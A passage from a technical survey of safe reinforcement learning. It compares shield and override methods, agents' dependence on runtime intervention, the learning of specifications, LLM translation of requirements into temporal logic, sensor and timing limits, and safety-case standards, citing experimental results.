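| Shield, proposed action stored with a penalty | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Shield, executed action stored | No data | No data | 5 |

If the learner stores the proposed action without a penalty, it credits acceleration with the result of braking. Training then doesn't discourage acceleration, and the car will crash if someone switches the shield off. The penalty makes braking the best choice again without requiring a crash. Storing the executed action gives an accurate record, but the learner gets no information about the other two actions. If acceleration earned a good reward farther from the obstacle, a neural network may apply that estimate near it too and keep proposing acceleration.

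More generally, an override changes the decision process that the learner has to solve. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe the change for overrides that replace unsafe actions. The new transition probabilities are

P′(s′ | s, a) = P(s′ | s, a) if a is safe in s

P′(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b ρ(b | s) P(s′ | s, b) otherwise

where ρ(b | s) is the probability that the override picks action b. The reward changes in the same way. Könighofer and colleagues point out that an algorithm that converges in an ordinary MDP also converges with a shield, as long as the shield stays fixed. But it converges to the best policy for the protected system, and that policy may propose unsafe actions freely. If the shield itself changes during training, this argument no longer applies.

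The type of override also affects which actions the learner experiences. At 20 m and 12 m/s, the barrier filter allowed only accelerations between −5 and −3.5 m/s². If an untrained policy proposes accelerations uniformly from −5 to +2 m/s², 79% of its proposals are unsafe. Projection changes all of these to −3.5 m/s², while replacement with a random safe action spreads them evenly between −5 and −3.5 m/s². Masking, also called pre-shielding, lets the policy choose only within the safe range.

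None of these methods lets the agent experience an unsafe state. Könighofer and colleagues note that this can slow learning, because exploring unsafe states can help an agent generalize and understand its task.

### Replacement, projection and masking compared

Krasowski and colleagues compared the three methods on a simulated pendulum and a simulated quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane and has to hover at a fixed point. All three methods used the same set of safe states. The learning algorithms were PPO with continuous actions, PPO with discrete actions, TD3, SAC and DQN. PPO is on-policy, so it learns only from recent runs of the current policy. TD3, SAC and DQN are off-policy and also reuse experience from earlier policies. The researchers trained each combination ten times.

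No method with an override violated the safety limits. The table shows how four of the algorithms performed on the quadrotor after training. Each entry gives the average reward (closer to zero is better), followed by the share of steps in which the override intervened. "Replacement" here means a random safe action.

| Algorithm | No override | Replacement | Replacement with penalty | Projection | Projection with penalty |
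|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous | −0.86 | −0.39, 23% | −0.28, 10% | −0.31, 47% | −0.33, 44% |
| PPO, discrete | −0.11 | −0.13, 2% | −0.11, 0% | −0.34, 46% | −0.24, 2% |
| TD3 | −0.90 | −0.19, 12% | −0.21, 13% | −0.25, 26% | −0.22, 26% |
| SAC | −0.88 | −0.15, 5% | −0.15, 5% | −0.20, 52% | −0.19, 49% |

Without an override, continuous PPO, TD3 and SAC had violation rates of 94 to 96% and very poor rewards, so any override was a large improvement. Discrete PPO learned to hover safely by itself, and no override improved its reward. With DQN, every version scored between −0.05 and −0.15.

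Replacement earned more reward than projection on average, but some of the gaps are small compared with the variation between runs. For discrete PPO with replacement, the standard deviation was 0.16. The two methods differ more clearly in how often the override intervened. Krasowski and colleagues explain that projection moves the system to the edge of the safe region, which leaves few safe actions at the next step. After a few unsafe proposals in a row, there can be almost none left. Small numerical errors also sometimes left the projection without a solution, so it needed a fallback.

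Averaged over all five algorithms, penalizing interventions gave the best rewards for both replacement and projection. The penalty reduced interventions from 46% to 2% for discrete PPO with projection but barely changed them for SAC.

Masking gave the best reward of any method with TD3 (−0.16) and one of the worst with continuous PPO (−0.43). The continuous version of masking that Krasowski and colleagues tested requires the safe range to have the same centre as the full range. For the example car, that centre is −1.5 m/s², which is unsafe at 20 m and 12 m/s, so this version would have no command available there.

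Storing the executed action harmed PPO badly. Continuous PPO scored −0.43 and discrete PPO −0.42, and the override intervened in more than 80% of steps. TD3 and SAC, trained the same way, scored −0.18 and −0.15, at least as well as with a penalty. PPO's calculations assume that the current policy chose the actions in its data, and an override breaks this assumption. Könighofer and colleagues recommend linking the reward to the action that the shield chose. The benchmark results suggest that this advice is reasonable for off-policy algorithms but bad for PPO.

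### Agents that depend on the override

These results come from agents that kept their override during testing. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) tested every agent both with and without an override. The researchers trained 880 agents, ten for each of 88 combinations of task, algorithm, override and penalty, and ran each trained agent 100 times.

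Most of the agents had to dock a spacecraft in two or three dimensions. The spacecraft started 100 to 150 m from its target and had to arrive at less than 0.2 m/s, under a speed limit that fell as it approached. The overrides were the four filters from the earlier docking comparison. Each uses an explicit or implicit safety check, and either switches controllers or makes the smallest safe change to the agent's action.

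With PPO and implicit switching in two dimensions, agents trained without a penalty for interventions docked in 92% of runs with the override and 34% without it. Agents trained with a penalty docked in 73% of runs with the override and 46% without it. In three dimensions, the penalized agents no longer needed the override to dock, succeeding in 89% of runs with it and 92% without it.

The next table shows results for PPO agents tested without an override. Each entry gives the share of runs in which the agent docked, followed by the average number of speed violations per run. The plain-penalty agents trained without an override and lost reward whenever they exceeded the speed limit.

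| Task | Type of override | Plain penalty only | Override, no penalty | Override with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D | Explicit, switching | 68%, 1 | 83%, 155 | 89%, 1 |
| 2D | Implicit, switching | 93%, 1 | 34%, 148 | 46%, 148 |
| 2D | Explicit, smallest change | 69%, 1 | 23%, 127 | 80%, 153 |
| 2D | Implicit, smallest change | 76%, 1 | 19%, 115 | 77%, 156 |
| 3D | Explicit, switching | 89%, 1 | 55%, 134 | 93%, 1 |
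| 3D | Implicit, switching | 79%, 1 | 44%, 152 | 92%, 1 |
| 3D | Explicit, smallest change | 89%, 1 | 54%, 133 | 89%, 6 |
| 3D | Implicit, smallest change | 80%, 1 | 0%, 90 | 0%, 78 |

The docking rate alone can hide an agent's dependence on runtime intervention. Agents trained with explicit switching and no penalty still docked in 83% of two-dimensional runs, but they broke the speed limit about 155 times per run.

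Hamilton and colleagues concluded that a plain penalty without an override was the most effective choice overall, followed by an override with a penalty. The docking rates support this only weakly. The plain-penalty agents had no override in training, so their four results for the same task should differ only by chance, yet they range from 68% to 93% in two dimensions. Chance could therefore also explain why the penalized override did better than the plain penalty with explicit switching, at 89% compared with 68%. The violations are stronger evidence, since plain-penalty agents averaged about one per run in every row, compared with more than 70 in half of the rows for the penalized override.

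The size of the penalty may explain part of this. Each intervention reduced an agent's reward by only 0.001, while exceeding the speed limit reduced it by at least 0.1 per step. In the two-dimensional task with implicit switching, the penalized agents needed about 108 interventions per run, for a total penalty of about 0.11, compared with a reward of 1 for docking. Hamilton and colleagues left the effect of the penalty's size for future work.

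They found that switching worked better for training than making the smallest safe change. They attribute this to the agent gathering more varied experience, since switching doesn't intervene until the last moment. Krasowski and colleagues' results for projection are consistent with this. The filter that makes a finished controller run most smoothly may therefore be a poor choice during training.

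Both studies also found that storing the executed action works poorly with PPO. In Hamilton and colleagues' experiments, no PPO agent trained this way ever docked without the override. On a pendulum task that nearly all the other agents solved, the PPO agents trained this way lasted an average of 65 steps out of 200.

Hamilton and colleagues concluded that PPO benefits more from an override than SAC does, but this comparison is less informative because SAC almost never docked under any condition. They suggest that SAC rarely docked partly because the task's designers chose its rewards with PPO in mind.

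Dependence on the override can be harmful even if the override always stays on, because a dependent agent keeps no safety margin of its own for cases where the safety model is wrong. Suppose the example car's policy coasts at 10 m/s until the shield makes it brake, 12 m from the obstacle. On the wet road, where the brakes deliver only 3 m/s², the car hits the obstacle. If the policy had learned to start braking at 20 m, the car would stop 3.3 m short of the obstacle on the same road.

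### Faster learning with an override

Könighofer and colleagues found that shielding clearly sped up learning in their two drone demonstrations. In the first, the shield assumes that a second drone is trying to cause a collision. The shielded agent never collided, and it learned to deliver its package in a fraction of the time the unshielded agent needed, though the unshielded agent eventually earned a similar reward. The shield handled the hard part of the task, which was avoiding the other drone.

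In the second demonstration, with wind and buildings, agents whose shields allowed a risk of 3% or 5% learned faster and earned more reward than agents with no shield or a zero-risk shield. These moderate shields kept agents from exploring the riskiest routes without forcing them to detour around the buildings, as the zero-risk shield did. Without a shield, the agent settled on a route with a fairly high risk of a crash.

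These are small grid worlds, and the shields had a good model of them. The shields stayed on throughout, so the learning curves don't show how much the agents themselves had learned about safety.

Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Act*, tested an override on an agent that chooses both a command and how long to hold it before the next update. It can hold a command for up to 0.4 s for a pendulum and 0.32 s for the other systems. Longer intervals save computing and communication, so they earn more reward. If a simple prediction shows the system tilting too far, a conventional controller takes over for the shortest interval and the agent loses 100 points. Haroon and colleagues then retrained the agent without the override or the penalty, with three training runs per setting.

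| System | Average interval with override | Average interval without override | Share of steps with an intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.385 s | 0.266 s | 0.4% |
| Pole on a cart | 0.308 s | 0.167 s | 0.04% |
| Quadrotor in a plane | 0.281 s | 0.222 s | 2% |

With both the override and the penalty, agents could use intervals 1.27 to 1.84 times as long as without them. The agents without them also strayed farther from the target position on the cart and the quadrotor. Since Haroon and colleagues removed both at once, the experiment can't show which helped. The low intervention rates suggest that the agents depended little on the override, but even a 2% rate means three or four interventions in a 50-second quadrotor flight.

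The figures also come from the best version of each agent saved during training. At the end of training, the quadrotor's average interval with the override had fallen to 0.151 s, and the override intervened in 12% of steps.

Haroon and colleagues also compared the override with a Lagrangian penalty based on the same prediction. The Lagrangian agents' intervals were 21 to 52% shorter than with the override, and on the quadrotor these agents exceeded the tilt threshold in 35% of steps. The paper lists zero tilt violations for the override "by construction", although according to its appendix, the theorem doesn't directly guarantee a tilt below the threshold.

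PPO did badly on the pendulum, with a best average interval of about 0.09 s, compared with 0.397 s for DQN. Haroon and colleagues think off-policy algorithms learn more easily from rare, large penalties. Hamilton and colleagues found the reverse, so the better type of algorithm for training with an override seems to depend on the task and its rewards.

### Unequal comparisons and small tasks

Much of the disagreement between studies comes from their choice of baseline agent. Krasowski and colleagues' unprotected agents received no penalty for violations, and Haroon and colleagues removed the intervention penalty along with the override. In Hamilton and colleagues' two-dimensional docking task with explicit switching, agents trained with neither an override nor a penalty docked in 47% of runs when tested alone. The penalized override's 89% is a large gain over that baseline, but it falls within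 the 68 to 93% that a plain penalty achieved without any safety model.

A penalty alone is an option only where violations during training do no damage, as in a simulator. For an agent that must train safely, Hamilton and colleagues recommend combining an override with a penalty.

Hamilton and colleagues also tried to replicate earlier safe reinforcement learning studies from their original code and found three kinds of unfair comparison:

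- Only the safe agents had an easier set of starting conditions.
- The ordinary agents had to keep going after a crash, so they also had to learn how to recover from situations that no real vehicle survives.
- Researchers had tuned the settings of the safe method but left the ordinary method at its defaults.

When Hamilton and colleagues corrected for these, almost all the claimed improvements disappeared. Many papers also showed only one training run, which makes it easy to pick a lucky one. Hamilton and colleagues don't say how many studies they checked, so it's unclear how common the problem is, but their account is still a good reason to distrust older reports of large gains from an override.

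The two largest experiments here date from 2022. Their results aren't obsolete, since PPO and SAC are still in use, but the tasks were very small. Krasowski and colleagues trained their quadrotor policies, networks with two layers of 64 neurons, for 200,000 steps. The CRAX benchmark of 2026 trained each policy for 500 million steps, 2,500 times as many. With that much simulated experience, an unprotected agent has time to learn from its crashes, so a faster start matters less.

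Krasowski and colleagues expect their results to carry over to real systems, because engineers often describe a complex system with a simpler model plus a disturbance. This is a good argument for the safety check, which needs only the simpler model, but a weaker one for learning, because a policy that takes in camera images still has to explore and generalize over all its inputs. They acknowledge that more complex benchmarks are needed to confirm which method is best. Some of the studies they survey rank the methods differently. In a study on energy management, a fixed fallback did better than random safe actions, whereas random actions usually did better in Krasowski and colleagues' own quadrotor tests.

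Hamilton and colleagues reasoned that a trend that holds across their three tasks would probably hold in harder ones. But one of the main results changed with the number of dimensions. With implicit switching and a penalty, agents depended on the override in two dimensions but not in three.

Haroon and colleagues' largest system, a quadrotor with 12 state variables, didn't follow the pattern of their smaller ones either. Removing the override barely changed the average interval (0.310 s compared with 0.302 s), although the aircraft tilted about twice as much. A Lagrangian penalty did as well as the override and produced no violations. Haroon and colleagues ran training only once per setting and had also switched from DQN to SAC, so the system's size may not explain the difference.

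## Whether the specification and the sensors capture the hazard

Every check described so far compares a formula with measured signals at certain moments. A proof, shield or monitor can work exactly as designed, with a correct model of the brakes, and still miss an accident. The example car shows three ways this can happen:

- The formula may leave out a hazard. The stopping requirement, ◇[0,5] (v ≤ 0.1), is fine for a car that only moves forward. But if the car rolls backward down a hill at 3 m/s, its speed is −3, which satisfies the formula with a robustness of 3.1. A car at rest scores only 0.1. The formula doesn't mention the pedestrian behind the car.
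- The sensors may report the wrong state. If the camera software takes a pedestrian for a shadow, the distance reading refers to the next object down the road, and the shield lets the car accelerate.
- The check may come too late. At 12 m/s, a monitor that runs every half second may not notice a new obstacle until the car has travelled another 6 m.

### Learning requirements from recordings

Operators often leave their constraints unstated, so researchers have tried to recover them from data. Specification mining automatically generates formal specifications from recorded behaviour or informal descriptions. Its most ambitious form learns both the structure of a formula and the numbers in it. Manganaris and colleagues consider this intractable for the full STL grammar, because there are too many possible formulas and recordings alone give little guidance. Many methods therefore start from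 a template and learn only the numbers.

Recordings of safe runs alone don't show where the safety limit lies. Suppose the example car's log contains three safe runs, with closest distances of 2.6, 4.6 and 18 m. "Always at least 2.6 m" fits this log, but so do "always at least 1 m" and the true limit, "always at least 2 m". Unsafe runs would narrow the range of possible limits, but the logs of a working system contain very few.

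Yifru and Baheri (2024), in *Concurrent Learning of Policy and Unknown Safety Constraints in Reinforcement Learning*, took an early step toward learning the limits and the policy together. An engineer supplies a template, such as "never exceed speed c", with ten safe and ten unsafe runs. The method then works in rounds:

1. Choose the numbers that best separate the safe runs from the unsafe ones.
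2. Train a policy with a Lagrangian method, with a cost of 1 for each step that violates the resulting formula.
3. Record 50 runs of this policy and ask an expert to label each one safe or unsafe.
4. Stop if enough of them are safe (75 or 90%, depending on the task). Otherwise add them to the data and start again.

Three simulated tasks took 6, 9 and 17 rounds on average, so the longest needed about 850 labels. In a running-robot task, the method learned a speed limit of 3.35, although the true limit was 3.21. The learned formula still classified every labelled run correctly, so matching the labels doesn't prove that the learned limit is right. This can happen if no labelled run had a top speed between the two limits.

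Another task had eight circular hazards with unknown positions. The method placed one of them about 0.6 units from its true centre, which is more than the hazards' radius of 0.4. The final policy averaged 24.3 violations per episode, compared with 4.9 for a policy trained on the true positions and 48.8 for one trained without constraints.

In these experiments, a program that knew the true rule supplied the labels, so the results don't show how well the method works when people make labeling mistakes. The method also learns only thresholds, not deadlines, and a template about speed can't reveal a hazard unrelated to speed. Yifru and Baheri acknowledge that the method doesn't guarantee a safe policy.

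### Translating English into temporal logic

Most requirements start as English sentences, and language models can now translate many of them into LTL. In *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026) measured how often these translations are wrong. They counted a translation as correct only if it is satisfied by exactly the same sequences of states as the reference formula.

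The table shows the share of wrong translations in three tests. The first has 599 commands for a mine rover, such as blasting a vein and then leaving the blast zone within 60 seconds. The rover recognizes a fixed list of 36 facts, and each command combines up to three requirements from eleven families. The second has 678 instructions for a robot that visits numbered places, moves objects and takes photos. The third has 1,992 sentences about coloured regions, and its formulas are more deeply nested.

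| Translator | Mine rover | Robot errands | Nested formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.8% | 9.0% | 26.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.8% | 11.5% | 26.7% |
| Schön and colleagues' translator | 4.6% | 20.0% | 33.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, fine-tuned | 16.4% | 19.9% | 47.8% |

Schön and colleagues' own translator is small enough to run on a Raspberry Pi. For the first two tests, it answers a fixed list of questions, such as whether the instruction names a place to avoid, and a program assembles the formula from the answers. The formula is always well formed, but the translator can express only requirements that its questions cover. The questions cover 674 of the 678 reference formulas for the robot errands.

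Even the lowest error rate is a problem for a system with many requirements. If each translation has a 3% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, a set of 20 has a 46% chance of containing at least one error.

Automatic checks catch few of these errors. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) reports that 86.2% of its system's outputs were well formed, possible to satisfy and not trivially true, but only 27.8% had the intended meaning, so more than half passed these checks and were still wrong. Current models make fewer errors, but the checks still don't test whether a formula means what the engineer intended.

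A formula can also have the right structure but refer to the wrong signals. It might, for example, use a car's speed over the road when the engineer meant its speed relative to the car in front. *GinSign* (2025) tested two earlier translators that got the logical structure right in 95 to 100% of cases. When each fact in the formula also had to match the correct part of the system, their accuracy fell to between 39 and 74%.

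Longer and more deeply nested formulas are harder to translate. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (Bayat, Ozay and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on sentences made from randomly generated formulas. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, was right 69% of the time, and accuracy fell as the formulas grew. On robot navigation tasks, the same model was right only 48% of the time. Finding a controller was far more reliable than translation. When a translation was correct and the software supported it, the software found a controller in 97% of cases, and every one of those controllers satisfied its formula.

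Sometimes the English itself is the problem. Consider "If the alarm sounds, then from that point on the car must stay at rest." It has at least two translations:

alarm ⇒ □ rest

□ (alarm ⇒ □ rest)

The first formula applies only if the alarm is sounding at the start. If it sounds a second later, the formula allows the car to keep driving. The second formula covers an alarm at any time, which is almost certainly what an engineer would want. Yet one of the worked examples in Bayat and colleagues' prompt pairs a sentence of this form with the first formula.

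All these tests use LTL, and Schön and colleagues leave STL to future work. An STL translator would also have to get the thresholds and time limits right.

### Acting on an uncertain state

Even a correct formula depends on accurate signals. When the sensors are imprecise, a monitor can keep track of every state that fits the readings so far. Suppose the example car's distance sensor may be wrong by up to 3 m, while its speed reading is exact. At 10 m/s, a reading of 30 m means the obstacle is between 27 and 33 m away. After one second of coasting, it must be between 17 and 23 m away. If the sensor now reads 22 m, that reading on its own puts the obstacle between 19 and 25 m away. Only distances from 19 to 23 m fit both readings, so the earlier reading narrows the estimate.

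A shield for such a system allows an action only if it is safe in every state that remains possible. At 10 m/s the car needs 22 m to coast safely for another second, so the shield makes it brake, even though the obstacle may be 23 m away.

Tracking the possible states is easy for one distance but difficult in general. A model with 600 states has 2⁶⁰⁰ possible sets of states, though most may never occur. Sebastian Junges's research overview, *Runtime Assurance and Enforcement*, describes monitors for models in which some events have known probabilities and others, such as another driver's decisions, do not. The standard ways of estimating the state don't scale to this combination, but the main monitoring questions remain tractable. The overview also lists work on readings with imprecise time stamps and on shields that ensure a system modeled as a partially observable MDP reaches its goal with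 probability 1. Junges and others have used such shields in reinforcement learning.

Some learning methods also allow for uncertainty about whether a statement such as "the robot is in the office" is true. Manganaris and colleagues found specification languages that handle either randomness or partial observability, but none that handles both.

All of these methods fail if the true state is not among those they consider. If the camera software mistakes a pedestrian for a shadow, the shield receives the same input as on an empty road, so any rule that lets the car accelerate on the empty road also lets it accelerate toward the pedestrian. A better safety model or a stricter risk limit doesn't help, because the shield still can't distinguish the two cases.

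Engineers can give the monitor the classifier's error rate, but this can create false confidence. Suppose the classifier misses 1% of pedestrians in any one image. If the errors were independent, it would miss a pedestrian in five consecutive images only once in ten billion cases. But the classifier may miss someone in dark clothes at night in all five images for the same reason, so the true figure could be close to 1%.

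A second sensor is more useful if it fails for different reasons than the first. For example, a radar can measure the distance to an object without having to recognize it. If the shield uses the shorter of the camera and radar distances, the car can still brake for a pedestrian that the camera misses. However, it will also brake more often for harmless objects.

Manganaris and colleagues describe a falsification method that first searches for perception errors that would make the controller violate its specification. It then looks for real errors in the perception network and uses what it finds to improve the search.

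### How long a check remains valid

Even an accurate sensor reading is out of date by the time the brakes respond. The example car, travelling at 12 m/s with full braking at 5 m/s², needs 16.4 m to stop and keep its 2 m gap. If its brakes respond 0.5 s after the check, it travels another 6 m first and needs 22.4 m. If it could also be accelerating at 2 m/s² during the delay, it could travel 6.25 m and reach 13 m/s before braking, so it needs 25.15 m.

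Malik (2026), in *CIPS* (Certified Information Persistence Systems), turns this reasoning into a general rule. Let L be the fastest rate at which the safety margin can shrink and Δt the time between checks. If the margin is at least L × Δt at one check, the system must still be safe at the next. A margin of m therefore lasts at least m/L seconds.

At a distance of 20 m and a speed of 12 m/s, the example car's margin, d − 2 − v²/10, is 3.6 m. While the car accelerates at 2 m/s², the margin shrinks at no more than 18.2 m/s as long as the speed stays below 13 m/s. The next check must therefore come within 3.6/18.2 s, or about 0.2 s. Malik points out that research on monitors and shields typically assumes instant or fixed-rate checks, whereas this rule is used to calculate how long the system can wait.

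Malik's main example is a vehicle that must stay at least 3 m behind another. The gap can close at up to 8.5 m/s, and the system checks it every 0.3 s. The gap could therefore shrink by 2.55 m between checks, so the system acts when it falls below 5.55 m. In a 100-second simulation, the system needed 15 radio messages, compared with 2,127 at a fixed rate.

However, each message takes another 0.1 s to arrive. In the theory, the message is sent 0.1 s before the gap would cross the threshold, which requires predicting the gap. The paper's algorithm instead sends it only after a check finds that the gap is already too small. In the worst case, the gap is 5.56 m at one check, 3.01 m at the next, and 2.16 m by the time the message arrives. A threshold of 6.4 m would cover both delays. The simulated gap never fell below 4.41 m, so the simulation didn't test this case.

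The theory also assumes that each intervention immediately returns the system to a safe state, but a vehicle needs time to slow down after receiving a radio message. The margin therefore has to include the stopping distance, as it does for the example car.

A person can change the situation between the check and the action. *Execution-Time Validation of Context-Carrying Action Intents in Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems* (D'Agati, Tricomi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a language model that selects a conveyor restart. While the model is still processing or waiting for confirmation, an operator pauses the line to clear a jam. A shield would detect the pause only if its specification included the state of the line and it checked that state again just before releasing the command.

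In the experiments, even a late check missed pauses if it used a copy of the plant's state. The missed pauses occurred between a few milliseconds and more than 100 ms after the command was submitted. These misses stopped only when the controller that held the original state ran the check in the same cycle that executed the command.

Designers can attach a version number for the state to each command, so that the controller can refuse the command if the number has changed. The number has to cover the right information. When it covered the whole plant, unrelated updates could make the controller refuse every valid command. D'Agati and colleagues tested software controllers and say that their results don't certify safety.

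### Safety cases and standards

Engineers need some way to bring the evidence about formulas, sensors and timing together. They usually do this in a safety case, which *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) defines as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. AMLAS builds this argument for a machine learning component in six stages. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, adapt it to reinforcement learning under the name AMLAS-RL:

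1. Define the system, its surroundings and the safety requirements that the learned component must meet.
2. Translate these into requirements that the developers can use.
3. Plan the training, the developers' tests and a separate verification. Ordinary AMLAS produces datasets at this stage.
4. Train the policy and test it.
5. Have an independent team verify it, using a plan that the developers haven't seen.
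6. Test it as part of the complete system and record its failures.

If a stage reveals a problem, the team returns to an earlier one. Imrie and colleagues demonstrate this with a simulated delivery vehicle. The vehicle must reach its goal before its energy runs out in at least 60% of missions, collide with an obstacle in at most 10%, and spend no more than 20 time steps in areas that might damage its cargo.

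| Test | Reached the goal | Average steps in unsafe areas | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers, 1,000 runs | 60.2% | 15.9 | 7.6% |
| Verifiers, 500 random runs | 60.8% | 15.5 | 5.4% |
| Verifiers, 250 runs starting near the obstacle | 57.6% | 23.5 | 7.6% |
| Model checking | 60.4% | 17.5 | 5.8% |

The vehicle passes the general tests but misses two of its three targets when it starts near the obstacle, so Imrie and colleagues advise returning to stage 3. The independent team was right to test this situation separately. But with only 250 runs, the difference between 57.6% and 60% could easily be due to chance.

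A more serious problem is that the limit on unsafe areas applies to each mission, but the test results are only averages over missions, so the vehicle may have broken the limit in the general tests too.

AMLAS assumes that the system's safety requirements are correct and leaves the evidence for them to the wider safety case. In the example, the limit of 20 steps came from a hazard and operability study, in which specialists systematically look for ways a system could depart from its intended behaviour. The simulator reproduces the vehicle and its range sensors perfectly, so the example doesn't test what happens when a sensor is wrong.

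Industrial standards also begin with hazards. Under ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, manufacturers identify the hazards that malfunctions could cause. They rate each hazard by severity, how often the situation arises and how easily people could control it, and then set safety goals. Imrie and colleagues note that conventional functional safety standards have not dealt with the peculiarities of machine learning.

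ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but its design or performance isn't good enough. For example, a camera that mistakes a pedestrian for a shadow may have no fault in the usual sense. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI in road vehicles, and UL 4600 calls for a safety case for autonomous products. A shield or STL monitor can supply evidence for such a case, but the developers still have to show that its formulas cover the hazards they found.

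### Whether short requirements are easier to get right

Critics of lightweight methods say a partial specification is likely to miss the hazard that causes the accident. Supporters reply that people can read and discuss a short requirement, whereas errors in a long specification or a reward function are hard to spot.

Bayat and colleagues' models translated short formulas more accurately than long ones, which supports the reply as far as writing formulas is concerned. There is less evidence that people reliably notice a wrong formula. Bayat and colleagues' software turns each formula back into plain English and asks the user to confirm it, but they leave the effect of this step to future work. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) describes an error that is easy to miss because the formula looks like a correct "if this happens, do that" rule.

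The AMLAS-RL paper prints short formulas that swap collisions with reaching the goal. It uses 2 for a collision and 3 for reaching the goal, but the formulas require outcome 2 with a probability of at least 0.6 and outcome 3 with a probability of at most 0.1. As printed, they require the vehicle to crash in most missions and seldom reach the goal. The printed reward also has a sign error. It subtracts a negative cost, so the vehicle gains 10 points for a collision. The reported results match the intended versions, so the software was probably correct.

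A reader can find the mistake in the formulas by comparing two lines, which supports the case for short requirements. But the mistake still reached the published paper, so short requirements weren't enough to prevent it. It would have been obvious if the formulas had used the words "collision" and "goal" instead of the numbers.

Missing hazards are harder to find than wrong formulas because they don't appear in the specification for a reviewer to check. Full verification has no advantage here, since a proof covers only the properties that someone wrote down. This is a reason to spend some of the effort saved by lightweight methods on studying hazards and watching simulated runs that satisfy every formula. For example, an engineer who watched the runs with the highest stopping scores would soon see a car rolling backward down a hill.
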